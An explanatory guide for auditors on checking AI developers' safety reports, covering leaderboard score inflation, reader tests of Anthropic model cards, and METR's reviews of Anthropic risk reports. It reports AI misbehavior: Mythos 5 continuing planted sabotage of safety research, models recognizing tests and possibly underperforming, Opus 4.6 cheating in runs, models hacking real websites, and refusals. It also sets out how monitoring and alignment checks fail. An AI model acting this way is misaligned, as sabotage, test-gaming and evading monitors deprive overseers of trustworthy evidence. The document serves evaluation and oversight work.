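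Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions each had a rating with a standard error of ten points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that every developer could submit models for testing, so one that submitted fewer wasn't treated unfairly. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models, because nobody else could test them.

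Neither reply addresses the role of luck when a developer picks its highest-scoring version. Votes cast after the release would correct for that luck if the site calculated the public rating from those votes alone. They wouldn't help if the released model differed from the one that earned the rating. Forlini recalls that Meta denied publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. An auditor who finds a leaderboard ranking in a developer's report should ask how many versions the developer submitted and whether the ranked version is the one it released.

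A model's score can rise because the index changed, even if the model didn't improve. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gave scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's later table lists the same models at 63.1, 62.1 and 60.9. All three rose by about two points, which suggests that the index changed rather than the models. Comparing Astra's 61.2 in the new table with Opus 5's 61 in the old article would make them seem about equal, but Opus 5 was almost two points ahead on the same version. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis replaced that newer version too, the day after ARC Prize published its results.

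Dashboards also go out of date, as any copy of METR's January time horizons did in March. Epoch AI's overview of ECI mentions 41 benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59. The list is more reliable because it comes directly from the settings of the current fit. The auditor should look for the date of each entry as well as the date of the page.

Dashboards and news outlets copy developers' figures without labeling them. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had given Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the two harnesses. Epoch is more careful and sorts its 59 benchmarks by source. It runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. But someone who sees only a model's final ECI can't tell how much of it relies on developers' reports. ECI also uses the highest score across a model's settings, so it can reflect a level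 of effort that few customers would pay for.

A match between a developer's figure and a dashboard's proves little if the dashboard copied the developer's number. The auditor should find out who ran the test before counting the match as confirmation.

### Which safety metrics have a public counterpart

Public dashboards mostly cover what models can do, including some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's ECI includes two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, although the Cybench scores come from developers. Epoch AI also combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate cyber index to examine claims about Mythos Preview. METR publishes its own time horizons. For these abilities, an auditor can often find a second figure to compare with the developer's.

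Measures of model behavior are much harder to match. The alignment table in OpenAI's Astra post has six rows, and Anthropic's models have scores in only one, an internal test of safety in computer use. In that test, Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22% for Sol. OpenAI ran all the models in a generic harness, without the extra protections its own products normally have. That is a fair basis for comparison, but OpenAI also wrote the test and chose tasks likely to cause misbehavior. Another row, "Impossible ExploitGym", lists a score of 100% for Astra and none for any other model, and the table doesn't indicate whether a high score is good.

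A public metric may not measure the same thing as a developer's metric of the same name. OpenAI reported that Astra reduced the hallucination rate from 12.2% to 4.2%, while TNW reported a fall from 92% to 51% on a test by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's test appears to measure the model's false claims about its own abilities, and Artificial Analysis's measures errors about general knowledge, so neither improvement confirms the other. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, found that OpenAI's system card didn't give the number of questions in its test.

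*Evaluation Cards* reports that only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks come solely from developers, compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. But the project can collect only results that are public and in a usable format. Anthropic runs its own browser-attack tests, self-harm conversations and biological red-teaming, and no dashboard reruns them.

For such a metric, the auditor can compare the figure with the developer's earlier reports, if the test hasn't changed, and with the findings of outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. Developers could also run each other's safety tests. OpenAI has tested Claude models on its computer-use benchmark, so an auditor could ask OpenAI to share the tasks with Anthropic, then check whether Anthropic also measures 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

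## Testing whether readers understand the report

Anthropic's June card gives two very different scores for how Fable 5 handles longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately in 96% of them in Anthropic's own app, but in 58% through the API, which other companies use to build their products. The app adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that the API test left out. A company building a counseling chatbot on Fable 5 would draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate table if it remembered only the 96%. To find out how often readers make such mistakes, the auditor has to give people the card and ask them questions about it.

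### Writing questions with known answers

Different readers need different things from the same model card. A regulator has to decide whether to ask the developer for more evidence, so the stated level of risk and the developer's confidence in it matter most. A company deploying the model needs to know which protections its own product will have. A researcher wants to know which scores are comparable. A member of the public may only want to know whether the app is safe for a relative, and may read only the summary. The auditor should write separate questions for each group and report the results separately, since a card that works well for researchers can still work badly for all the other groups.

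A good test question describes a decision and has one right answer, which the auditor can point to on a page of the card. This works better than asking people whether they found the card clear, because someone who has misunderstood it may well say yes. Before any reader sees the question, two members of the audit team should each answer it independently, using the body of the card. If their answers differ, either the question is badly worded or the card is ambiguous. If the card is ambiguous, the audit can report that as a finding even before testing readers.

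One wrong option in each multiple-choice question should be the misreading that worries the auditor. Every question also needs the option "the card doesn't say", and that should be the right answer to at least one question.

These five questions use Anthropic's June card.

| Reader | Question | Right answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Did Anthropic conclude that Mythos 5 without safeguards would be little help in making chemical or biological weapons? | No. It placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but thinks it could significantly help well-resourced groups (page 3) | Yes, because the model is below the threshold |
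| Deploying company | Your chatbot will use Fable 5 through the API with no system prompt. How often did the model respond appropriately in longer test conversations about self-harm? | 58% (page 79) | 96% |
| Deploying company | With the safeguards in use in June, which did best against attacks hidden in web pages: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8? | Opus 4.8 (page 97) | Mythos 5 |
| Researcher | In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, how often did Mythos 5 compromise safety research when nobody had set it up to? | Never (page 129) | 14% |
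| Member of the public | How often does Fable 5 respond appropriately when real users of the app talk about self-harm? | The card doesn't say. An AI model played the users in the test (pages 72 and 79) | 96% |

The third question is hard because on page 91 Anthropic calls Fable 5 its "most robust generally-available model" against prompt injection. In the browser test six pages later, Opus 4.8, which is also generally available, does much better with safeguards than Mythos 5 (0.5% against 6.5%). Opus 4.8 with extended thinking off also did better than Mythos 5 when neither model had safeguards, which is the condition Anthropic might say page 91 describes.

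### Running the test

The auditor should recruit people who do the job in question, such as staff who buy software for hospitals, and leave out anyone who works for the developer or has already read the card. Ten people per group will expose the worst problems. If 30% of readers would misread a sentence, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten will misread it. Estimating that percentage precisely takes far more people.

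Participants can consult the card as they answer, and the time limit is close to what their work would allow. For each answer, the auditor records whether it is right, how long it took and how sure the participant was, from 0 to 100%. Time matters because few people at work will spend 25 minutes looking for one number.

Suppose 20 hospital buyers read a model card. Eight of them get the second question right, and the group's average confidence is 85%, which exceeds their accuracy by 45 points. With a different card, 8 of 20 buyers might also get it right but average only 45% confidence. Those buyers know they are unsure and would probably ask the developer before going ahead, so the first card is more dangerous.

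It also helps to give half of each group only the executive summary. These readers can reasonably answer the third question with "it isn't in the summary", but an answer of "Mythos 5" suggests the summary misled them. If readers with the full card do just as badly, the body needs work too.

The auditor can then suggest new wording and test it on new readers, because the first group has already seen the questions. The summary of the self-harm results could read: "In longer test conversations, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of cases in our app but 58% through the API without a system prompt."

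### Checks that need no readers

An auditor working alone can find many of the same faults, starting by comparing each summary sentence with the section it summarizes. In the June card, these four sentences need more words.

| Summary (pages 3–4) | Body | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the app's system prompt "largely dealt with" the self-harm and child-safety issues | The prompt did less to stop the model validating self-harm as a way of coping (page 80), and API customers don't get it by default | Business customers have to work out that the fix doesn't cover them |
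| Mythos 5 scores between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests | True of prompt injection, but it refused 90.25% of malicious coding requests, below both of the others at about 95% (page 88) | "Safety tests" could mean either kind |
| The models rarely refuse harmless requests, including in tests of bias and integrity | Fable 5 refused more political requests than other recent models, though it often complied in part (page 83) | The exception is missing |
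| The model "does sometimes still" act recklessly or destructively | It did so more often than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic calls the result "an apparent regression" (page 132) | "Still" suggests that nothing has changed |

None of the four sentences is plainly false. The last is the most misleading, even though such behavior was rare. Anthropic flagged 1–2% of sessions in a test designed to provoke the behavior.

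Anthropic explains the term "over-refusal" in the summary, but not "uplift", "regressions" or "interpretability analyses". A lay reader may not realize that a model that can "uplift" a threat actor can help someone do harm.

The auditor also checks that readers can tell whether a high or low score is better on each metric. In the June card, a low "refusal rate" is better on page 72, where the requests are harmless, and a high one is better on page 88, where they are malicious. Anthropic states this in both captions, but someone who copies one column into a slide could easily leave it out.

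Charts need labeled axes, a stated unit and a visible full range. Anthropic scores many behaviors from its automated audit on a scale that goes up to 10, but many of its charts cut off the top of the axis, as the captions mention. On an axis that ends at 2, scores of 1.5 and 1.8 would look far apart, even though both are near the bottom of the full scale. A higher score can mean a behavior was more frequent or more severe, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a model did something mildly bad often or something very bad once.

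Baselines can also change between cards. For the chapter on harmful requests, Anthropic replaced some prompts about violence and changed how it combines results. The scores for Opus and Sonnet models now average runs with extended thinking on and off, while those for Mythos and Fable come only from runs with it on. Therefore, part of any gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in that chapter may come from the thinking setting. Anthropic discloses this on page 70, nine pages before the self-harm scores.

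A summary can give a risk level without making clear what the earlier level was. In the June summary, Anthropic writes that its assessment of alignment risk "remains" low. In the summary for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it describes the risk as low rather than very low. Someone comparing the two would find "low" in both and couldn't tell when the level changed. The auditor should ask Anthropic for the exact level in each document, with dates.

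Finally, the auditor records the page of the card that first mentions each unfavorable result and the page that first gives the number. Simula's criticism of the June card is largely about how far these pages are from the front.

### Simula's charge against the June card

Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assessed how open and checkable the documents were, but did not test the models. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, and independent benchmarkers have had similar trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, they couldn't test Mythos 5 because it wasn't public. With Fable 5, the API returned refusals for flagged prompts, so they had to either count these as failures or retry them with Opus 4.8. Artificial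 Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

More seriously, Simula charges that Anthropic reported three safety regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline. The charge holds better for some of the regressions than for others.

It is weakest for self-harm. Anthropic mentions "some regressions" in this area in the executive summary, on page 3. The numbers don't appear until page 79, but the summary does alert readers to the problem.

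On prompt injection, the charge is fair about the browser test, because the summary leaves that test out. But Simula's own claim that the model and its safeguards are worse at blocking these attacks is too broad, since Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan benchmark and in the coding and computer-use tests.

The third regression is the UK AI Security Institute's finding on compromised safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the method, as used on earlier models. In one test, the model works as a research agent inside an AI company, and the testers watch for sabotage. In the other, a separate AI model writes the start of a research task, including the first steps of sabotage. The tested model receives this as its own history, and the testers record whether it corrects the problem or continues the sabotage.

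In the first kind of test, Mythos 5 never compromised the research. In the second, it actively carried on 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. AISI told Anthropic that models may never encounter such planted histories in real use, but it still considered the increase noteworthy, partly because a model that has drifted into bad behavior might persist in it.

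Anthropic doesn't mention this result in the executive summary, where it describes Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 on alignment. In the launch post, Anthropic likewise calls the level of misaligned behavior low and similar to Opus 4.8's. The result first appears on page 100, in the alignment chapter's summary, where Anthropic gives no number and says it doesn't consider the result "fully novel or actively dangerous". The 14% figure is on page 130. Simula is right that a reader of the headline wouldn't learn of the result.

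However, Simula's account has a similar fault. Simula reports that Mythos 5 is "about seven times more likely to compromise safety research tasks" than older versions, but doesn't mention that the testers had planted the sabotage. Most people would conclude that the model sabotages research on its own initiative, which AISI did not observe.

The sevenfold difference also depends on the baseline. In its earlier round, AISI measured 7% for Mythos Preview, and 14% is only double that. That round used a pre-release snapshot and less realistic test environments. AISI reran the older models for the June card, so 2% is the better comparison, but readers who find both figures need that explanation.

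Anthropic also left good news out of the summary. Mythos 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 7.2% of AISI's cases, about half the rate of Mythos Preview. So not all the omissions make the model look better, though the missing bad news matters more to someone judging risk.

Simula also objects to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without notifying users. This safeguard appears to be the first version of the protection against building rival models. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed it to work like Fable 5's other safeguards. An auditor who cites such a critique should check which version of the card the critics read.

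Simula rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for disclosing contamination and for comparing its models with rivals', and it found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. As one example, thezvi noticed in *GPT 5.5* that the model's score on OpenAI's prompt-injection test had fallen to 96.3% from its predecessor's 99.8%. The failure rate rose roughly eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, though the drop in the score looks small. An auditor could show some readers the success rates and others the failure rates, then ask both groups how much had changed.

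### Research with users

*Evaluation Cards* reports interviews with technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff, held between February and April 2026. The abstract gives the number of people interviewed as 10, but the main text gives it as 12. All the policy interviewees wanted clear takeaways, because they have little time to piece together technical results. Nearly all the interviewees wanted to know whether someone else could reproduce a score.

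The project therefore shows the same records in a research mode and a summary mode. The research mode lists the missing settings by name, while the summary mode displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark also has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended audience.

Plain wording can still leave out what a reader needs. The summary mode reduces the scoring rule to one sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher". A regulator reading the results of a hacking test can't tell from that sentence whether a high score is good or bad.

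The interviewees liked the tool, and one thought it saved a huge amount of time. But these are the opinions of a handful of professionals, and the project hasn't yet done its planned usability testing. Its two modes are therefore still based on a well-founded guess about what readers will understand.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) made a more drastic attempt in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, a post for the newsletter Free Systems. They tried to fit the most useful parts of each release's documentation onto something the size of a Pokémon card. The result, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models. GPT-6 Astra's card shows a large 99.9 for ARC-AGI-3, labeled "Interactive reasoning · human-relative efficiency". The label doesn't name the harness, and Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard one. A reader who compares that card with another model's may mistake a difference between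 harnesses for a difference between models.

### Whether long cards inform or bury

Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words and reported that the average system card has 30,700 words. The average across all 22 documents is about 21,600 words, so the higher figure presumably leaves out the shorter model cards. Reading 30,700 words at 240 words a minute takes more than two hours.

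Even specialists may not read a whole model card. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the June card, thezvi admits to skipping parts because at 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure'". A long card may still lack important facts. After reading the November card for Mythos 5.2, thezvi still wanted to know what result would have crossed Anthropic's second biology threshold, and cheema couldn't work out how common evaluation awareness was.

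On the other hand, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 card by someone who read all of it, credits Anthropic's transparency with making the critique possible. Simula's critique also relied on that transparency, since its most striking example comes from page 130. In a 30-page card, the AISI section might well have shrunk to the sentence on page 100, and no outside reader could have calculated the "seven times" figure or noticed what was missing from it.

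All of this evidence comes from people who chose to study a card closely, and none of them measured what a regulator or customer would understand from it. It still suggests that the complaint that cards bury bad results is mostly about their summaries. Cutting the body would remove evidence that specialists use, while a summary giving the worst result from each chapter, with its number and a page reference, would add perhaps half a page.

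An auditor could test this by randomly assigning readers to get the full card, the existing summary or a revised summary, then asking each group the five questions above. A fourth group could ask the questions of an AI model that has the card. Some people already read these documents this way, although thezvi had to use Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 wouldn't answer questions about its own card.

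## Testing whether the safety conclusion follows from the results

Someone who understands every number in a system card may still be unable to judge the conclusion drawn from them. In April, Anthropic wrote of its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, that "catastrophic risks remain low". The company inferred this by comparing results with thresholds, making assumptions about how AI research works, and then using its judgment. If any of those steps fails, the conclusion can be wrong even though the figures are correct.

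### Laying out the argument

The auditor writes out the argument in five steps: the result, the threshold, the reason for the threshold, the assumptions and the final judgment. For each step, the auditor asks the developer what would have led to the opposite conclusion. If the developer can't name anything, that step gives readers no reason to believe the conclusion, because the developer would have reached it whatever the test showed.

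Thresholds need care because a developer may decide what one means only after seeing the results. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" capable groups build novel ones. In the April card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this by making people generally more productive. It interpreted the threshold as requiring much more help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August risk report, the new threshold is whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, which leaves out other ways it might help.

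The narrower reading may well be closer to the real danger, but the auditor should still report the verdict under both readings. Mythos Preview crossed the threshold as written but, in Anthropic's view, not as intended.

### Does Mythos Preview speed up AI research?

Anthropic also concluded in April that Mythos Preview doesn't dramatically accelerate AI research. Dramatic acceleration is a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk.

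| Link | What Anthropic gave | What would have pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 1 of 18 surveyed staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher; staff put their productivity gain at about 4 times | A gain of roughly 40 times; no figure for the survey |
| Threshold | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace | A lower bar, such as a 50% speedup |
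| Reason for the threshold | To catch the early stages of a loop in which AI speeds up AI development | Evidence that the loop can start well below a doubling |
| Assumptions | Large productivity gains produce much smaller gains in overall progress | Evidence that progress closely follows researchers' output |
| Judgment | The model doesn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones | Nothing specific |

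Anthropic used to rely mainly on results from automated research tasks. If a model failed them, Anthropic could argue that it lacked abilities it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview did so well that Anthropic no longer counts the tasks as evidence either way. (Anthropic writes that the model beat top human performance on all of them, but its table shows the model scoring 77.2% on a compiler task, where 90% corresponds to 40 hours of human work.) Anthropic was honest to drop the tasks, but it did not replace them with anything equally objective.

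In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer might have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. The testers thought the task was unusually easy to automate because it was well defined and gave quick feedback. They also couldn't run a full test in the time they had, so the model might have done better with more time.

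The decision therefore rests mainly on the qualitative judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the final say under the policy. The officer relied on conversations with employees and observations of how research was going. Staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it didn't seem close to replacing them. Anthropic acknowledges that the basis for this judgment is "inherently difficult" to make legible, and it is less confident in the conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

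To make the judgment easier to follow, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, the user kept finding errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after twice asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. These examples came from internal reports of problems, so they show that the model has weaknesses but not how much those weaknesses slow research. A random sample of ordinary research tasks would be better evidence of that.

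An auditor can check how the officer reached the judgment, even though the judgment itself can't be recalculated. The auditor can ask whom the officer talked to, whether anyone disagreed, and whether there is a written record from before the decision. It would also help if the officer named a few tasks that the model can't do yet but that any model near the threshold could. Outsiders could then check the next model against that list.

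### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic's capability index, AECI, had started rising faster. This was the one result that seemed to suggest AI had doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking it hadn't.

| Reason | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|
| Interviews with the people involved traced the identifiable gains to human research | Can a reviewer see the interviews? Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support in public |
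| The index looks backward, at the work that went into building Mythos Preview | Could a flat trend have ruled out acceleration by the new model? |
| A fourfold productivity gain doesn't mean fourfold progress | How did Anthropic estimate the relationship? |
| Early claims that the model had made major discoveries shrank on closer inspection | Did anyone look for contributions that staff had underrated? |

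The second reason conflicts with another part of the card. Anthropic says its index of overall progress can rule out acceleration by AI, because AI can't be speeding up progress if progress hasn't sped up. But if the index reflects only the work of earlier models, the lack of a speedup couldn't have ruled out acceleration by Mythos Preview either.

The productivity argument is easier to test with numbers. Suppose overall progress speeds up by *u*^*e*, where *u* is the productivity gain and *e* is a number between 0 and 1. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the observed fourfold gain, or roughly 40. Solving 40^*e* = 2 gives *e* ≈ 0.19, so a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.3 times. The conclusion would be wrong only if *e* were at least 0.5, because a fourfold gain would then at least double the pace. If Anthropic's estimate is roughly right,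 *e* is well below 0.5, so the auditor should ask for the data behind that estimate.

### What METR concluded about the February report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) or its arguments, both about Opus 4.6. The February report rated the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible" and the risk from automated research "very low".

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers an earlier, separate version of the sabotage argument. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and the unredacted text, including five passages missing from the public version. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall rating and with five of the eight arguments about particular ways the model could cause harm, and mostly agreed with the other three.

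METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect dangerous aims if Opus 4.6 had them. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the assessment. METR marked its view of that claim "uncertain", partly because the model might recognize artificial test scenarios. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In its own tests, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way.

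METR only mostly agreed with three of the arguments, all of which relied on this assessment. It still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, but its review of the revised version (METR, 2026) still included the objection about sensitivity.

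Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments on the model's ability to act covertly had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about the other experiments, which is a sensible response to finding an error in one of them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is more critical. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR saw the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and some results from internal monitoring.

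The lowest answer participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who believed the chance was 49% could have chosen it, so even if all 16 participants had done so, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told participants that the survey would help decide whether to rule out a higher safety level, and followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk.

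Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one participant had never directly answered the question, so this statement was inaccurate. Anthropic was expected to correct it.

METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. If METR had relied only on the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. An auditor should likewise report separately whether a conclusion seems right and whether the published argument supports it.

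The Mythos Preview survey avoided one of these problems because Anthropic didn't follow up with the 18 participants. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. If the four don't include the one, that is five of 18 (28%). In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 (31%) gave similarly high answers before the follow-ups, although Anthropic considers that model far less capable. Either the survey is poor at distinguishing models or the samples are too small. With 18 people, the 95% interval around 28% runs from about 10% to 53%.

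### The latest reviews and Anthropic's reply

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, which covers models up to 15 July. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

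The latest is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR had much greater access this time, including extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor shouldn't treat agreement with one of these conclusions as agreement with the other.

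METR published a broader assessment of Anthropic's research the same day. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If more than half of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone had raised the pace to at least about 1.45 times the old rate.

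Whether that crosses the threshold depends on the policy's wording and the period measured. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks "dramatic acceleration" has already happened on her reading of the policy. Under the April wording, which gives a doubling as its example, METR's central estimate would put AI's contribution somewhat below the threshold. But that estimate is an average over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the current rate could be higher.

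The new figures also provide a rough check on Anthropic's April assumption about productivity. Staff using its most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With *e* at 0.19, that would speed up progress by a factor of 1.6, which is close to METR's estimate. This match isn't strong confirmation, because the productivity figures come from interviews and informal polls, and METR had warned in its earlier review that people are poor judges of AI's effect on their work.

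This suggests that the threshold was close enough to make qualitative judgment a weak basis for future decisions. It doesn't prove that the officer was wrong about Mythos Preview in April, since METR was assessing later models and had more data.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

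Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. He promised a report on Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its policy. An auditor should compare that report with METR's list of redacted evidence.

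### When a model recognizes a test

METR's objection about sensitivity depends largely on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the developer can accurately report an excellent score that is very little evidence of how the model behaves outside tests.

A clean test result can be much less informative if dangerous models recognize the tests. As a simplified example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, the tests catch 90% of such models, and safe models always pass. A clean result lowers the chance of dangerous aims to 1.1%. Now suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognizing the tests and behaves well throughout if it does. The tests would then catch only 18% of dangerous models, and the same published score would lower the chance from 10% to only 8.4%.

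Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarizes Anthropic's position in the August risk report. The company thinks models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and admits that it measures this imperfectly. A model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities could also deliberately do badly on it. So recognizing a test can make a model look better behaved, less capable, or both.

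The ambiguous 43% awareness figure in Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of the measurement problem. Selecting transcripts in which the model doesn't mention a test isn't enough to solve it, because researchers still can't confidently rule out subtler awareness, as Anthropic cautions on its Alignment Science blog.

An auditor also can't correct a score by assuming that awareness always improves behavior, as OpenAI's finding about warnings showed. The auditor should ask the developer to compare behavior in more and less realistic versions of the same test and report the difference next to the main score.

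### How much several weak kinds of evidence add up to

The warning from Redwood Research's Alex Mallen about results outside the tested settings applies especially to alignment assessments. thezvi points out that a dangerous model has the most reason to behave differently when it knows it is being tested, so good scores are weakest as evidence of safety when the model is dangerous.

Developers reply that they don't rely on tests alone. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also considers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training and limits on the model's relevant abilities. According to Kumari, Anthropic says in the August report that it wants arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

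Several weak checks can together provide stronger evidence than one, depending on how much their failures overlap. Suppose three kinds of checks would each miss half of all dangerous models, and the chance that a model has dangerous aims is again 10% before testing. If the checks fail independently, all three would miss only one dangerous model in eight, and three clean results would reduce the chance to 1.4%. If they all miss the same models, the second and third checks add nothing, and the chance falls only to 5.3%.

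Anthropic's checks fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers believe, so the same ability could weaken both tests and monitoring. thezvi also notes that Anthropic admits many of its other claims would fail if its models were very good at acting covertly.

Monitoring has failed in simpler ways too. According to thezvi, models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. This is a reason to ask for tests of the monitoring itself, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary use is equally poor.

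The absence of major incidents in public use is evidence that depends less on the tests, and it clearly influenced METR's reviews of Opus 4.6. But this evidence comes too late to inform a release decision, and it doesn't exist for models that Anthropic uses only internally, such as the unreleased Model 2 in the August report.

The auditor can test how much the conclusion depends on each kind of evidence by removing that evidence, along with everything that relies on it. Without the alignment assessment for Opus 4.6, three of the eight arguments about sabotage would be weaker, but the remaining evidence would still give some support to a low rating. So critics are right that the assessment alone is weak evidence, but that isn't enough to reject the overall conclusion. Several of the checks could also fail for the same reason, which makes the developers' case weaker than the number of checks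 suggests.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low". In the report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic explains that its individual claims still supported "very low", but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. An auditor should ask how much more uncertainty would have raised the rating again.

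## Writing the verdict and getting errors corrected

After checking a figure, the auditor has to tell readers in a few words how far they can rely on it. The Texas State Auditor's Office uses four verdicts for the figures that government agencies publish about their own performance. These verdicts suit most safety metrics but work badly for the many that count rare events.

### The four verdicts

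The rules below come from the Texas State Auditor's Office's *Selected Performance Measures at the Texas Facilities Commission* (2025), an audit of the agency that maintains state buildings. Controls are the routines that keep a figure accurate, such as a written procedure or a check by a second person.

| Verdict | When auditors give it |
|---|---|
| Certified | The figure is within 5% of the correct one, and the agency has controls to keep it accurate |
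| Certified with qualification | The figure is within 5%, but the controls have weaknesses or the agency departed from the metric's definition |
| Inaccurate | The figure is off by 5% or more, or at least 5% of the sampled records contain errors |
| Factors prevented certification | Records are missing, controls are too weak to ensure accuracy, or the agency departed from the definition and auditors can't work out the right result |

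An earlier audit, the Texas State Auditor's Office's *Performance Measures at the Texas Emergency Services Retirement System* (2019), follows the 2012 edition of the office's guide for agencies. The office issued a new edition, *A Performance Audit Guide*, in 2022. Because the retirement system had no written procedures, none of its three figures could get a verdict better than "certified with qualification". One got that verdict after auditors checked 122 benefit payments and found them all correct.

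Under the 2019 rules, an agency with strong controls but no source documents could still get "certified with qualification", whereas under the 2025 wording missing records are enough to prevent certification. The newer rule suits AI metrics better and is close to GAO's approach to deleted files.

The next table applies the verdicts to three invented safety metrics and to one real figure, Anthropic's misprinted speedup for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

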